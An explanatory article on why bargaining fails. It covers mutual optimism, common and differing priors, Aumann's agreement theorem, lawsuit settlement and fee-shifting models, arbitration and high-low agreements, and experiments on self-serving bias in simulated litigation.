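# How differing priors and self-serving beliefs about the fallback make bargaining fail

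## What a fallback and a prior are, and when a deal is possible

Bargaining fails when parties who could all have gained from an agreement do not reach one. Strikes, trials and wars are standard examples. Each uses up money, time or lives, so both sides would usually have been better off settling beforehand on roughly the terms the fight produced. One of the oldest explanations for why they don't settle, which *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) traces to John Hicks in 1932, is that both sides are too optimistic. Each expects to do so well if the talks fail that no agreement can match what both of them expect. This is puzzling because two sides that both expect to win the same contest cannot both be right, and one might expect them to notice.

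### Reservation values and the bargaining range

Suppose two parties have a fixed sum, S, to divide, and care only about how much money they can expect. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The value that a party expects from its fallback, after the costs of a breakdown, is its reservation value: the least it will accept. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two reservation values. A deal that gives x to party 1 and S − x to party 2 needs the consent of both, so x has to be at least r₁ and S − x at least r₂. The deals that meet both conditions make up the bargaining range, which Yildiz calls the contract zone. The range is empty when

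r₁ + r₂ > S,

and the talks then end in impasse, whatever the parties' skill and whatever rules they negotiate under. When r₁ + r₂ is no greater than S a deal is possible, though the parties may still miss it, for instance because one of them holds out for too much.

Each party works out its reservation value from its own beliefs, and the two parties' beliefs may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose two printers, Ines and Karl, are the only candidates for a contract that will earn $100,000. They can take the job jointly and split the money. If they cannot agree on a split, each spends $10,000 preparing a competing bid, and one of them wins the whole contract.

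| Ines's estimate of her own chance | Karl's estimate of his own chance | Ines's reservation value | Karl's reservation value | Shares for Ines that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 to $60,000 |
| 80% | 20% | $70,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 to $90,000 |
| 55% | 55% | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 to $55,000 |
| 70% | 70% | $60,000 | $60,000 | none |

If Ines puts her chance at a and Karl puts his at b, the reservation values add up to $100,000 × (a + b) − $20,000. When the printers agree about the odds, a + b equals 1 and the total is $80,000. The range is then $20,000 wide, exactly the cost that a deal saves, and it makes no difference whether they agree on even odds or on a clear favourite. Mutual optimism, where a + b exceeds 1, eats into the range. It closes the range altogether only when a + b exceeds 1.2, that is, when the excess is larger than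 the joint cost of a breakdown as a share of the prize. (The same comparison, with court costs and chances of winning at trial, governs the settlement of lawsuits.)

Yildiz points out that the range can be empty even though, however the breakdown turns out, some deal would have been better for both. If Ines wins the bidding, she ends with $90,000 and Karl loses $10,000, and both would have preferred a split of $95,000 to $5,000. The same is true with the roles reversed if Karl wins. But they have to choose a split before they know who would win, and when each sees a 70% chance of winning, no single split satisfies both. Given their own beliefs, they each think the breakdown is worth what it costs. Anyone who applied one set of odds to both of them would conclude that it wastes $20,000.

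### The common prior and Aumann's theorem

Whether Ines and Karl can both keep believing in a 70% chance depends on where those figures come from. A person's prior is the set of probabilities she starts with, before she sees any evidence about the case. She then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the evidence, and the result is her posterior. Under the assumption of a common prior, all parties start from the same probabilities, and their posteriors differ only because they have seen different evidence. Economists also call this assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) describes it as ubiquitous in the literature on differing information, and lists bargaining among the many fields whose models rely on it.

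The game theorist Aumann (1976) proved a surprising consequence of this assumption in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that both know the fact, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, let P be the smallest set of possible situations that both people commonly know to contain the true one. Ines's information divides P into separate pieces Pⱼ, one for each body of evidence she might have received. Her posterior q₁ for the event E is common knowledge, so it is the same in every piece. If p is the common prior, then p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ p(Pⱼ) for each j, and adding up the pieces gives p(E ∩ P) = q₁ p(P). Karl's information divides P into different pieces, but the same addition with his posterior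 q₂ gives p(E ∩ P) = q₂ p(P), so q₁ = q₂.

Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people regard every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one announcement may not be enough, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. They then have to keep announcing and revising their figures until they match. Two people can also know each other's figures and still disagree. Aumann constructs a case with four equally likely states where one person holds 1/2, the other holds 1/3, and both know it. They still disagree because the person at 1/3 cannot be sure that the other knows the 1/3 figure.

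If the two printers have a common prior, they can hold clashing 70% estimates only while those estimates are based on evidence they haven't shared. Perhaps Ines knows that her presses are faster, and Karl knows that the client likes his work. If they state their estimates honestly and believe each other, the estimates must change until the two chances add up to 100%, which restores the $20,000 range. But a bargainer gains by claiming a stronger fallback than she has, so Karl has reason to doubt Ines's 70%. Talks between parties with a common prior can therefore still fail because neither believes the other.

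### Why parties with a common prior do not bet

When two optimists fail to agree, they are in effect betting against each other. Compared with an equal split, Ines and Karl each stand to gain $40,000 by winning the bidding and lose $60,000 by losing it. Each takes the gamble because each thinks the odds are favourable. Some results about betting are therefore relevant to bargaining.

Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) showed that traders who have already made every exchange they want will not trade again merely because each receives private information, provided that they agree on how to interpret such information. This is because the other side's willingness to bet is evidence that the bet is a bad one. Their example has two outcomes, red and blue, and five possible situations, numbered 1 to 5, in which the chance of red is 80%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 20%. The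 person betting on red learns only whether the situation is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. The person betting on blue learns only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". In situation 3, given how likely the situations are, each puts the chance of winning at 2/3 and, based on this information alone, would be glad to bet a dollar at even odds.

Each bettor can also reason about what the other knows. In situation 1 the blue bettor knows that red is likely and declines. So a red bettor who has learned "1 or 2" can infer that an acceptance means situation 2, where red has a 25% chance, and he declines too. By the same logic, the blue bettor declines on learning "4 or 5". A red bettor who has learned "3 or 4" can therefore infer that an acceptance means situation 3, where the odds are even and he has nothing to gain. If both are even slightly averse to risk, they refuse a bet that each had thought favourable.

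*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) reaches a similar conclusion about talks themselves. If two parties share a prior and each knows what sort of information the other may have, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. *Charges and Bets*, by Hellman and Pintér, states the general theorem that people can find a bet from which all of them expect to profit if and only if their beliefs could not have come from a common prior. (With infinitely many possible situations, the "if" half needs either a technical restriction or a broader notion of probability.) This test requires only people's current beliefs, not what they believed before the evidence came in.

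### Three sources of conflicting expectations

Private information, non-common priors and self-serving bias can all produce the same pair of 70% estimates. They differ in what happens when the parties reveal their beliefs to each other.

Private information is evidence that one party has and the other lacks, and sharing it honestly removes the conflict it causes. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) imagine two witnesses, John and Mary, who glimpse a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old Ford, while Mary thinks it was a newer Chevy. If they would believe the same things given the same evidence, Mary should treat John's opinion as a sign of something she missed, and she has no reason to favour her own glimpse merely because it was hers. She also shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next estimate of the car's age will be higher or lower than the one she has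 just given, because if she could, she would already have adjusted her own. With real people, however, if John has said six years and Mary then says three, Mary can usually predict that John's next figure will be above three. Cowen and Hanson report that this sort of persistent disagreement also appears in controlled experiments.

Parties with different priors also learn from each other's evidence, but they still disagree after pooling all of it, and they expect to. In the standard models everyone's prior is common knowledge, so each party can calculate in advance what the other would conclude from any given evidence. Yildiz points out that when differing priors delay a deal, both parties can know from the start that it will come late, whereas private information makes delay only a possibility, since some parties typically settle at once. How much the parties still disagree depends on how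 far apart their priors are. Hellman proved that if this distance, suitably measured, is δ, it cannot be common knowledge between the parties that each expects to gain δ times the largest stake in a bet. Slightly different priors therefore make the parties only slightly optimistic, and the cost of a breakdown will often outweigh that optimism.

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts or fairness in favour of one's own side. The belief depends on the role, so if Ines ran Karl's firm, she would come to think his bid the stronger. Disclosing estimates does little to correct the bias, because each party discounts the other's estimate as partisan but not its own. Cowen and Hanson treat such beliefs as the product of priors under which each person thinks he reasons better than others, so in a formal model the bias can look like a case of non-common priors. But a party with an unusual prior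 knows where she and her rival disagree, while a biased party thinks it has merely followed the evidence and may well expect a neutral observer to agree. People also condemn the bias when they see it in others, as when a school administrator favours his own son for an award. And a judgment of fairness is not a probability, so Aumann's theorem does not limit how long two parties can disagree about it.

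### May rational people start from different priors?

Harsanyi argued for a common prior, Aumann reports, on the grounds that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference should come from evidence. Cowen and Hanson add that evidence rarely settles a disputed matter completely, so if every prior were acceptable, almost every belief would be too. Few people accept that. Most already require a person's beliefs today to follow from her beliefs yesterday and what she has learned since, which amounts to requiring a common prior for the same person on both days.

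The opposing case begins with economists' own theory of choice, which derives both a person's utilities and her probabilities from her preferences. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let the utilities be personal but not the probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, applies the point to social events, which include most fallbacks in bargaining. Repeated observation may lead people to agree on the odds of a natural event, but the outcome of a strike or an election depends on what people believe, including about each other, so there is no frequency independent of those beliefs to converge on.

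Everyday behavior also suggests that people have different priors. They openly disagree for years with opponents they respect, and they bet on sport. Investors buy shares from one another on opposite views of the same company. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (1995), Morris showed that traders with different priors will pay a premium for an asset whose dividends they are still learning about, because each hopes to resell it to someone more optimistic. He used this to explain a puzzle in the pricing of newly listed shares. A lack of betting is weaker evidence about priors, because people with different priors may still refuse to bet. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris found that two such people may refuse both sides of a bet over a range of odds if each suspects that the other knows something they don't.

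Aumann granted that open disagreement might count against equal priors, but thought the evidence inconclusive, since people may respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic errors. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman identified assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his slogan omits, including that the parties commonly know what their shared prior is and commonly know that each updates by Bayes' rule. If any one of them is relaxed a little, two people with the same prior can openly hold different probabilities. So when jurors remain divided after weeks of honest debate, at least one of Aumann's assumptions has failed, but it need not be the common prior.

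The economist Robin Hanson tried to settle the matter by asking where priors come from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) he imagines each person holding a "pre-prior": beliefs about the world and about which priors nature will hand out, formed before she knows which one is hers. He then imposes a consistency condition that he calls pre-rationality. For party 1, with pre-prior π, it reads

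π(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E).

One party's prior for an event E must equal the probability that her pre-prior gives E once she learns that nature assigned p₁ to her and p₂ to the other party. That probability is p₁(E), which does not depend on p₂. She must therefore regard the other party's prior as uninformative about E, given her own, and believe that her own prior would have been different only in situations where E was more or less likely. If she grants that E would be just as likely had nature swapped the two priors, the priors must agree about E.

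Few real differences in outlook meet that condition. Suppose that genes make some people optimists, and that a woman inherited the optimism gene while her sister did not. Which sister inherits the gene is random and has nothing to do with whether optimism is warranted. If the woman accepts this, Hanson's condition does not allow her to keep her extra optimism. To keep it, she would have to dispute the origins of their beliefs by claiming that the process that shaped hers was more reliable than the one that shaped her sister's.

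The argument depends on Hanson's condition, which *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a sympathetic commentary, calls "not clearly right". One objection is that all reasoning has to start somewhere, and a starting point isn't irrational just because its owner can imagine having had another. The condition makes it hard to defend optimism that comes only from a negotiator's temperament, but it doesn't make such optimism rare. According to Cowen and Hanson, people who have studied the theory of disagreement still disagree, and almost any two of them could quickly name several matters of fact on which they differ.

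## Settling a lawsuit when both sides expect to win

Lawsuits are useful for studying failed bargaining because the fallback is a definite event (a court's judgment) and each side can put a figure on what it expects. Between 1971 and 1973, William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner worked out when conflicting forecasts of that judgment make a settlement impossible. In *Suit, Settlement, and Trial*, Shavell (1982) then asked how the answer depends on who pays the legal costs.

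### When conflicting forecasts rule out a deal

Suppose a court will either order the defendant to pay J or dismiss the claim. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at p₁. The defendant puts the chance of the same event, a win for the plaintiff, at p₂, so an optimistic defendant has a low p₂. A trial costs the plaintiff c₁ and the defendant c₂, and both care only about expected money. The plaintiff expects p₁J − c₁ from a trial and will take nothing less. The defendant expects to lose p₂J + c₂ and will pay nothing more. They cannot settle when the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum, which happens when

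p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂)/J.

This is the condition the two printers faced, with p₁ − p₂ as the measure of mutual optimism.

Let J be $100,000 and let each side's costs be $10,000, so that the threshold is 0.20. If the plaintiff's estimate is 0.70 and the defendant's is 0.40, the plaintiff demands at least $60,000 and the defendant offers at most $50,000, so they cannot settle. If the defendant's lawyer persuades him to raise his estimate to 0.55, his maximum rises to $65,000, and both sides would accept any settlement between $60,000 and $65,000. As with the printers, only the gap between the estimates matters. Estimates of 0.25 and 0.10 also leave a $5,000 range, from $15,000 to $20,000.

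Litigants may also disagree about how much the court will award. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, summarizes Shavell's result that the parties then go to trial if the plaintiff's forecast of the expected award exceeds the defendant's by at least their joint costs. With estimates of 0.70 and 0.40, the forecasts differ by $30,000, which is more than the joint costs of $20,000, so the parties go to trial.

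A gap below the threshold makes a settlement possible but not certain, as Klerman and Lee point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). Private information may still prevent a settlement. In legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk's model, as Landeo describes it, the defendant knows how strong the plaintiff's case is, but the plaintiff does not. The plaintiff makes a single demand, set at what a typical defendant would pay, and a defendant who knows the case against him is weak refuses it. Both would have gained from settling at a lower figure, and neither started from an unusual prior.

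### Who pays the costs

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, while under the British rule the loser pays for both. Shavell compared these two systems with a pair of one-sided rules, one kind to plaintiffs and the other to defendants. Under the British rule, with total costs C, the plaintiff expects p₁J − (1 − p₁)C and the defendant expects to lose p₂(J + C). They cannot settle when

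p₁ − p₂ > C/(J + C),

which is a lower threshold than C/J. The table applies all four rules to the same $100,000 claim with estimates of 0.70 and 0.52.

| Rule | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Largest gap that leaves a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | $60,000 | $62,000 | 20.0 points |
| A losing defendant pays all costs; a losing plaintiff pays only its own | $67,000 | $67,200 | 18.2 points |
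| A losing plaintiff pays all costs; a losing defendant pays only its own | $57,000 | $57,200 | 18.2 points |
| The loser pays all costs | $64,000 | $62,400 | 16.7 points |

These litigants settle under the American rule, where each side pays its own legal costs, but go to court under the British rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs. Under the American rule, they expect a trial to cost them $20,000 in total, which is more than the $18,000 by which their forecasts of the award differ. Under the British rule, the plaintiff sees a 30% chance of paying the $20,000 and the defendant sees a 52% chance, so the costs they expect to bear add up to only $16,400, which is less than $18,000. This total is $3,600 lower than under the American rule because each side thinks the other is more likely to lose than the other side itself does.

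The British rule may not produce more trials overall, because it also changes which claims people bring. A plaintiff with this claim has reason to sue with a 10% chance of winning if she pays only her own costs, but needs a chance of nearly 17% if losing means paying both sides' costs. The calculation also holds legal spending fixed, although litigants who expect the other side to pay may well hire more expensive lawyers.

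### Risk and all-or-nothing judgments

A litigant who dislikes risk will give up some money to avoid a trial, which widens the bargaining range. If each party in the first example would pay $6,000 to avoid the risk, then with estimates of 0.70 and 0.40, the plaintiff's minimum falls to $54,000 and the defendant's maximum rises to $56,000, making a deal possible. One might therefore expect litigants to settle most readily when the court's decision is all or nothing.

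Disputes over wills do not fit that expectation. Andreoni and Madoff (2007), in *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, cite research in which courts had to resolve fewer than 8% of ordinary civil suits but 40% of contested wills. The 40% figure comes from nine years of records in a single county, and families fighting over an inheritance may have other reasons not to compromise. But American judges also have less discretion in these cases, since they can only uphold a will or gift or strike it down, whereas in an injury case the court can choose almost any sum.

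Andreoni and Madoff show that optimism does more damage under the all-or-nothing rule. In their model the judge forms a view, q, of the strength of the plaintiff's case on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge with discretion awards the plaintiff the fraction q of the money in dispute. Under a winner-take-all rule the plaintiff gets everything if q is above ½ and nothing otherwise. If the litigants have the same beliefs about q, the bargaining range is equally wide under both rules. Now suppose that the plaintiff, compared with the defendant, moves some probability from values of q below ½ to values above it. Each point of probability moved adds a full point to the plaintiff's chance of winning outright. It adds less to the average of q, because no value of q can rise by more than 1. So

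E₁[q] − E₂[q] ≤ P₁(q > ½) − P₂(q > ½),

where the left side is the prediction gap under discretion, as a share of the money in dispute, and the right side is the gap under winner-take-all.

In their example, each litigant sees a 60% chance that the judge will think their side stronger, and regards all values within each half of the scale as equally likely. If the winner takes all, the plaintiff expects 60% of the stake and the defendant expects the plaintiff to get 40%, a gap of 20% of the stake. If the judge has discretion to divide the money, those expectations are 55% and 45%, a gap of 10%. If a trial costs the two sides 15% of the stake in total, they can settle only when the judge has discretion.

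To test this, Andreoni and Madoff had 80 students at the University of Wisconsin play a brother and a sister disputing $400,000. The sister had driven their ailing mother to the bank to transfer a large account to her, and the brother accused her of undue influence. Each pair had 15 minutes to negotiate in an online chatroom. If they failed to agree, the money was divided as a real judge had decided after reading the same materials, and each paid $10,000 in fees. The students earned $3 for every $100,000. The two groups were about equally partisan. In both, brothers thought on average that a fair division would give them about $318,000, while sisters thought it would give the brothers around $110,000.

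Half of the 20 pairs who faced a judge with discretion settled, compared with a quarter of the 20 pairs who faced a winner-take-all ruling. The difference of 25 percentage points is imprecise because there were so few pairs, and its standard error in the simplest regression is 15 points. When Andreoni and Madoff control for how far apart each pair's opinions were, the estimated effect grows to between 28 and 47 points.

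The experiment fits the static model less well in another respect. Under discretion, the brothers guessed on average that the judge would give them $245,000, while the sisters guessed that the brothers would get $104,000. That gap is seven times the joint cost of going to court, so a typical pair should have had no bargaining range, yet half the pairs settled. Seven of the ten settlements were even splits. The students may have disliked the risk, been unsure of their forecasts or found an equal division hard to refuse.

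The result supports giving judges more latitude if the aim is to save the cost of trials. Patent owners who proved infringement used to get an injunction almost automatically, until the US Supreme Court ended that practice in a 2006 case involving eBay. Andreoni and Madoff expect more patent disputes to settle because of the ruling.

### Arbitration as a test of the theory

Public-sector pay disputes offer a similar comparison, and the evidence from them goes against optimism as a complete explanation. To prevent strikes, many American states send disputes that the union and employer cannot settle to an arbitrator. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can make any award. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits an offer and the arbitrator must choose one. Negotiators settle more often under final-offer arbitration. Farber and Bazerman (1989), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause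 of Disagreement in Bargaining*, used this difference to test whether optimism could explain failures to settle.

Their reasoning starts from the same arithmetic as the lawsuit. Let w₁ be the wage that the union expects from arbitration and w₂ the wage that the employer expects. Let K be the width the bargaining range would have if their forecasts agreed. The actual width is

K − (w₁ − w₂).

K measures how optimistic the parties can be before a deal becomes impossible. If optimism makes negotiations fail, and negotiators are equally optimistic under both systems, they should settle more often under the system with the larger K. In arbitration, K comes mainly from risk, because both sides will concede something to avoid an unpredictable award. Farber and Bazerman calculated K for a range of attitudes to risk, using existing estimates of how arbitrators decide. K was substantially larger in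 conventional arbitration, yet negotiators settle less often under that system.

The test is consistent with negotiators being optimistic. Bazerman and Farber's 1987 working paper cites an experiment in which bargainers gave their own final offers an average 68% chance of acceptance, although an arbitrator can accept only half of all offers. The conclusion is that something besides optimism must explain why talks fail more often under one system than the other.

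One reply concerns the assumption that optimism has the same effect under both systems. Andreoni and Madoff consider why final-offer arbitration produces more settlements even though it looks like a winner-take-all rule. They answer that the bargainers choose the two possible outcomes themselves. Each side wants the arbitrator to pick its offer, so each moves towards what it thinks the arbitrator favours. As the offers converge, the same overconfidence makes the two sides' forecasts differ by fewer dollars. If both sides give their own offer a 68% chance of being picked, their forecasts differ by 36% of the distance between the offers. That is $3,600 if the offers are $10,000 apart, but only $720 if they are $2,000 apart.

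This weakens the test but doesn't overturn it. Closer offers also make arbitration less risky, which weakens the parties' reason to settle. Optimists also may not moderate their offers. Andreoni and Madoff mention a model in which bargainers who think the arbitrator shares their view make exaggerated final offers, and other work in which extreme optimism makes the final-offer system fail. Optimism can therefore cause some breakdowns in arbitration without explaining the difference between the two systems.

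### Betting on the verdict

All of these models assume that a settlement is a fixed payment, but litigants who disagree about the odds can also bet on the verdict, and some do. In 2004 a semitrailer hit a pickup truck driven by Delbert Sanders. The defendants admitted liability but disputed how badly his back was injured, and the talks stalled with Sanders asking for $1.3 million and the defendants offering $500,000. Before the verdict, the parties signed a contract that guaranteed Sanders at least $300,000 and capped the payment at $1.5 million. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so he received $1.5 million.

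Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, made the first systematic study of these high-low agreements. Their litigants are optimistic but also dislike risk. If the court can make either a high or a low award, the best contract for the two of them sets the high payment above the low one by

D = ln{[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)]} / (a₁ + a₂).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the plaintiff's odds of a high award divided by the defendant's, and a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly each party dislikes risk. The parties want a larger bet the more they disagree and a smaller one the more they dislike risk. If they agree about the odds, D is zero and they should settle for a fixed sum.

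For example, suppose the court will award either $1 million or nothing, and keep the estimates of 0.70 and 0.40 and the costs of $10,000 each. Suppose also that each party is risk-averse enough to pay about $12,400 to avoid winning or losing $100,000 on a coin toss, which makes a₁ and a₂ both 1/400,000 in the formula. D is then about $250,000, so they might agree on a low of $400,000 and a high of $650,000. After costs, this contract is as good for the plaintiff as receiving $547,000 for sure, and no worse for the defendant than paying $529,000 for sure, so no fixed payment could do as well for both.

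Without a high-low agreement, these two would have settled for a fixed sum to avoid an extreme verdict. Such agreements can therefore lead to a trial in a case that would otherwise have settled, as well as limit the risk in a case that was going to trial anyway.

Prescott and colleagues then examined the claims that a large American insurer closed between 2004 and early 2009. They found 246 high-low agreements, with an average floor of about $44,000 and an average ceiling of about $161,000. In 99 of these cases the parties went on to trial or arbitration, and about two-thirds of the resulting payments fell between the two limits. As the model predicts, high-low talks and agreements were more common where legal costs were likely to be low and awards hard to predict. But the insurer's files did not record what the litigants believed or how they felt about risk, so the pattern cannot show that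 they were betting on their disagreement about the outcome. A plaintiff could also sign such an agreement for protection against a low award.

Such contracts remain unusual. They covered just under 4% of the insurer's claims that went to trial or arbitration. One plaintiffs' lawyer complained that they turn a judicial proceeding into "a wager", and the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements* reports that most jurisdictions restrict their use. Optimistic litigants who cared little about risk would want to raise the stakes above what the court could award, which might violate gambling laws. Even so, Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, argue that litigants need not choose between trial and settlement, because they can agree on part of a case and leave the rest to the court.

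In theory, the two sides can solve this problem by betting on their disagreements. Yildiz's *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (2002) considers two people who hold assets with uncertain payoffs, have no private information, and disagree about what future news will reveal. They propose contracts one at a time, and each offer expires as soon as the other person refuses it. If they can share every risk and bet on every event they disagree about, there is always an equilibrium in which they agree immediately.

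In one of Yildiz's examples, each of two owners is practically certain that tomorrow's news will favour his own asset. If they can trade only shares of the assets for money, they expect payoffs of 4 and about 4.24 (in units of satisfaction, not dollars) from waiting. No trade available today gives both of them that much, so they wait. If they could agree that whoever is right about the news takes both assets, each would expect 4.5, and they would sign today. Yildiz concludes that the earlier explanations attributing delay to optimism, including his own, depend on an unstated assumption that the parties cannot make side bets.

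The result only partly carries over to lawsuits. In his model, the news that decides the bet is free, but litigants who bet on a verdict have to pay for a trial. A high-low agreement lets them profit from their disagreement and limits their risk, but they still have to pay to go to court.

### Which disputes reach trial

If litigants go to court only when their forecasts are far apart, the cases that judges hear are an unusual sample of all disputes. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein developed this idea in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They derived each side's estimate of the odds from the facts of the case, whereas the earlier models took it as given.

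Klerman and Lee explain the model with negligence law. Each accident is a point on a line that measures how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff wins if the point lies beyond a legal boundary. Both parties know where the boundary is, but each observes the point's position with some random error. Each then works out the chance that the true position is beyond the boundary.

Suppose the defendant places the case one standard error further towards innocence than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff places it on the boundary, she estimates her chances at 50% and the defendant estimates them at 16%. The 34-point gap is well above the 20-point threshold in the $100,000 example, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard errors on the defendant's side, she estimates her chances at about 2% and the defendant estimates them at 0.1%. They disagree about the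 facts just as much, but both expect the defendant to win and their estimates are only about 2 points apart, so they settle. Close cases are therefore much more likely to reach court than clear ones.

Priest and Klein used this to predict that when the parties' errors are small, plaintiffs should win close to 50% of trials, whether the law is strict or lenient. Only cases very near the boundary then produce a large enough gap to prevent settlement, and about half of those lie on each side. The prediction requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A company that fears that a defeat will encourage further suits has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, so it will settle unless it is confident of winning, and plaintiffs should win fewer than half of the remaining trials.

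Klerman and Lee report that a large body of evidence confirms that tried cases are not a random sample, but that the 50% figure has had only modest support. The figure is also hard to test because it holds exactly only in the limit where errors vanish, and in that limit there are no trials. Researchers have done better by also testing the model's other implications. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) estimated trial rates and win rates together and found that the model fitted four of six types of case. Chang reports strongly suggestive evidence for the model from about half a million observations in Taiwan.

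A good fit still does not show that litigants reason as the model assumes. Priest and Klein's litigants each have a separate, imperfect view of the facts. If they share a common prior, a plaintiff who meets a stubborn defendant should take his stubbornness as a sign that she has misjudged the case. In the model, she ignores it and compares her own forecast with the offer. Gelbach (2016) shows that data can refute this rule only under limited conditions, which leaves room for rival explanations of the same trials. Klerman and Lee note that private-information models also imply that tried cases are an unrepresentative sample, although most do not imply a 50% win rate.

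Priest and Klein's model also assumes that errors are unbiased, so a plaintiff is as likely to underrate her case as to overrate it. Trials occur when the two sides happen to err in opposite directions. Experiments suggest that real litigants tend to overrate their own case, which would make large gaps between the two sides' estimates more common than unbiased errors would.

Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012), in *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, built a model that combines this bias with private information. The plaintiff knows her financial losses and the defendant does not, and each has a self-serving forecast of what the court will add for harms such as pain and suffering. Each also wrongly believes that the other shares that forecast. Bias on either side makes a trial more likely. The plaintiff's own bias commits her to a tougher position in the talks but leaves her worse off.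 A biased defendant also spends less on preventing accidents, because he underestimates what they will cost him in court.

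## The motorcycle-accident experiments on self-serving predictions

Real litigants differ in what they know, in temperament and in the lawyers they hire, so their conflicting forecasts could have many causes. In the early 1990s the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Colin Camerer and the legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff designed a simulated lawsuit that removes most of these causes. They gave pairs of students the same case file, randomly assigned them to opposite sides, and asked each student to predict what the judge would award.

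Loewenstein had already studied simulated strikes with the psychologist Leigh Thompson. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), they found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side. The lawsuit added a fallback whose value the students had to predict, and a correct answer to check their predictions against.

### One case file and two roles

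The materials come from a real case in Texas. A motorcyclist is suing the driver of a car for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of background facts, testimony and witness reports, and each knows that the other has read them. A Texas judge who read the same pages awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the students do not know this figure when they bargain.

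Before the talks, each student privately writes down a best guess of the judge's award and the settlement they think a neutral third party would consider fair. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version in which a guess within $5,000 of the real award earns a $1 bonus, which gives students a small reason to write what they believe rather than what they hope.

The students then have six five-minute rounds to settle. Each round ends with simultaneous sealed bids. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and the talks go on. If the sixth round fails, the judge's award takes effect, and by then each side has paid $25,000.

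The driver starts with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1. If the two settle at $30,560 in the first round, the motorcyclist leaves with $3.06 and the driver with $6.94. If they hold out until the judge imposes the same sum, the motorcyclist leaves with $0.56 and the driver with $4.44. In a later study, *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) replaced the money with points towards students' grades in a negotiation class. Their earlier work with the case suggested that this made no difference to the results.

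This design separates self-serving bias from the other two sources of conflicting expectations, private information and differing priors. Neither student has private information about the accident. They may well have different priors, since one may think judges are generous to injured motorcyclists and the other may not. But the roles are assigned at random, so the student who expects generosity is as likely to be the defendant as the plaintiff. Differing priors would therefore produce gaps in both directions, which would average out to about zero over many pairs. If plaintiffs consistently forecast higher awards than defendants do, the cause must be the role.

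### Forecasts, fairness and failed talks

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, ran the case with 160 undergraduates and law students from two universities. Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*, report that plaintiffs predicted an average award of $38,953 and defendants predicted $24,426, a gap of $14,527. The judge's actual figure was about $8,400 below the plaintiffs' average and $6,100 above the defendants'. Taken together, the students' predictions were quite accurate, but each side erred in its own favour.

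Plaintiffs and defendants disagreed more about what settlement was fair than about what the judge would award. On average, plaintiffs put a fair settlement at $37,028 and defendants at $19,318, a difference of about $17,700. Both sides expected the judge to award more than they thought fair, defendants by about $5,100 and plaintiffs by a small amount.

Pairs with a larger prediction gap were less likely to settle. The 1997 study, which used the same case with 49 pairs of MBA students, gives an idea of how strong this relationship can be. The gap averaged $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. (Nearly half of the pairs had first listed the weaknesses of their own case, an exercise intended to reduce the bias.)

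It is less obvious why gaps of this size should stop anyone from settling. A deal in the first round saves the two sides $50,000 in fees, so a gap of $14,527 leaves a bargaining range about $35,000 wide. But every failed round uses up $10,000 of that saving:

| Round | Joint fees that a deal still saves | Range left with a gap of $14,527 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $35,473 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $25,473 |
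| 3 | $30,000 | $15,473 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $5,473 |
| 5 | $10,000 | none |
| 6 | $0 | none |

These figures leave out any dislike of risk, which would widen the range. Even the ten pairs who failed in 1997 had about $8,000 of room for a deal on average in the first round, though it was gone by the second. So optimism usually did not rule out a deal at the start, but it left the students less time to find one, and they spent that time holding out.

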